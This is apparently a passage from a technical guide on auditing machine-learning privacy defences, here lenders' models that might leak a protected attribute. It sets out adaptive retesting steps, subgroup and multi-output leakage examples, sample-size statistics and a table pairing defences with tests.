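A defence that stops one attack may fail against another adapted to it. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) retested five defences meant to hide whether a record was in the training data of an image classifier. They adapted the attack to each defence, aimed it at the most exposed records, and found about ten times as much leakage as a standard test did. At similar accuracy, none of the five protected records as well as carefully tuned training with differentially private noise.

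Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in tests of face reconstruction. Changing the attack's objective and making it take larger steps raised its success against one defence from 10.5% to 69.2%. Neither study used tabular data, but a lender could make the same mistake by testing its protected model with an attack fitted to the original model.

A retest for S could work like this:

1. Fix the protected model and give the attacker everything that outsiders will see, in the same form.
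2. Train a new attack on the protected outputs, using people with known S who were not in the model's training data. Design it with the defence in mind and try several kinds of attack model.
3. Use other people with known S to set the attack's threshold and decide whether to flip its guesses.
4. Measure balanced accuracy on a third set of people, both overall and within subgroups.
5. Repeat the attack with different amounts of auxiliary data and with data from another place. For attackers who know the features, compare each result with that of an imputer trained on the same records.
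6. Attack all the outputs together as well as separately.
7. Run the whole test again after retraining the model, and whenever the applicants or their data change noticeably.

The third step guards against misleadingly low scores like VESL's on Census-19. Jayaraman and Evans' sizes of 50, 500 and 5,000 records are a reasonable choice for the fifth step, because access to a model's internal calculations helped their attackers most when the attackers had little data.

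Results for subgroups matter because leaks in opposite directions can cancel out. Hamman and colleagues describe an advertisement for expensive housing shown only to high-income white people and low-income Black people. If all four combinations of race and income are equally common, half of each racial group sees the advertisement and the overall parity gap is zero. But anyone who knows a person's income and whether they saw the advertisement can tell their race with certainty.

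Averages can also hide a few people who are badly exposed. Aerni and colleagues give the example of a "defence" that always reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data but protects everyone else's. Its average result improves as the dataset grows, even though that person still has no privacy. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov and Novruzova (2026) tested membership attacks on models trained with fairness methods and found differences between subgroups that the overall results did not show. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) warns that attacks designed for the average record can miss differences in risk between groups.

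Testing each output separately can also miss leakage. Suppose a bank decides on a loan and a credit card for each applicant. In group 1, half the applicants get both and half get neither, while in group 0, half get only the loan and half get only the card. Half of each group gets the loan and half gets the card, so neither decision alone reveals anything about an applicant's group, but the two together identify it.

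Leakage can grow even if the model never changes. If the share of group 1 living in zone A rises from 70% to 80%, and the share of group 0 living there falls from 30% to 20%, the lender's existing rule produces a gap of 36 points instead of 24. The accuracy of the colleague's best guess then rises from 62% to 68%. The lender would also need to recalculate a certificate like Jovanović and colleagues', because it describes the population the sample came from.

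### How many people the test needs

Suppose a retest on 400 people from each group gives a balanced accuracy of 53%. If the attack were only guessing, the share correct in each group would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 2.5 points. The standard error of their average is

½ × √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 1.8 points

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 49.5% to 56.5%. It includes 50%, so the result doesn't reliably distinguish the attack from chance. The 53% result would be barely significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, which looks only for results above 50%. That would be weak evidence if the assessor had tried several attacks and reported the best one.

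The interval doesn't show that the model is safe either. If the lender's limit on attack accuracy is 55%, the test is inconclusive because the upper end of the interval is 56.5%. To detect a true accuracy of 53% four times out of five, the lender would need to test about 1,090 people per group.

The size of the smaller group largely determines the precision. With 40 people in one group and 760 in the other, the total is still 800, but the standard error more than doubles to 4.1 points. An assessor who tests many subgroups is also likely to find apparent leaks by chance. In 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 corrects for this, but then only results above about 55.3% count as significant with 400 people per group.

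These intervals describe only the attacks the assessor ran. If the model has few possible outputs, such as score bands, the assessor can use Jovanović and colleagues' method to calculate a certificate, which is an upper bound on the success of any attack that uses those outputs.

The method replaces each group's estimated share of the people in a band with an upper confidence limit, and divides the permitted 5% chance of error among its estimates. With more bands, each has fewer people and a smaller share of that 5%, so the limits are looser. A lender that publishes five score bands can therefore prove a tighter limit on its leakage than one that publishes a hundred.

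### Choosing a defence and a test

| Situation | Defence to try first | Test that could expose a failure |
|---|---|---|
| S is an input, but the model can work without it | Delete S, then check the proxies | Compare approval rates, which may still differ between groups |
| S is a yes-or-no input that the model needs | Balance the training data with BCorr or VESL | Query each record under both values of S, try flipping the guesses, and compare with an imputer that knows the outcome |
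| S is a numerical input that the model needs | Average over noisy copies, unless the model is linear | Search for the values of S that fit each answer, and look at the people with the narrowest ranges |
| S is not an input, and outsiders see decisions | Train with a demographic parity constraint | Compare approval rates overall, within subgroups and across several decisions |
| S is not an input, and outsiders see scores | Release decisions or a few score bands, or use adversarial debiasing if they need full scores | Train a new, flexible attack on the released scores |
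| Several attributes need protection | Release fewer outputs and constrain each attribute and combination | Attack each attribute separately, then combinations such as race and sex together |
| Developers or outsiders receive repeated fairness audits | Limit the number of answers and add calibrated noise | Try to reconstruct S from all the past answers, with and without proxies |
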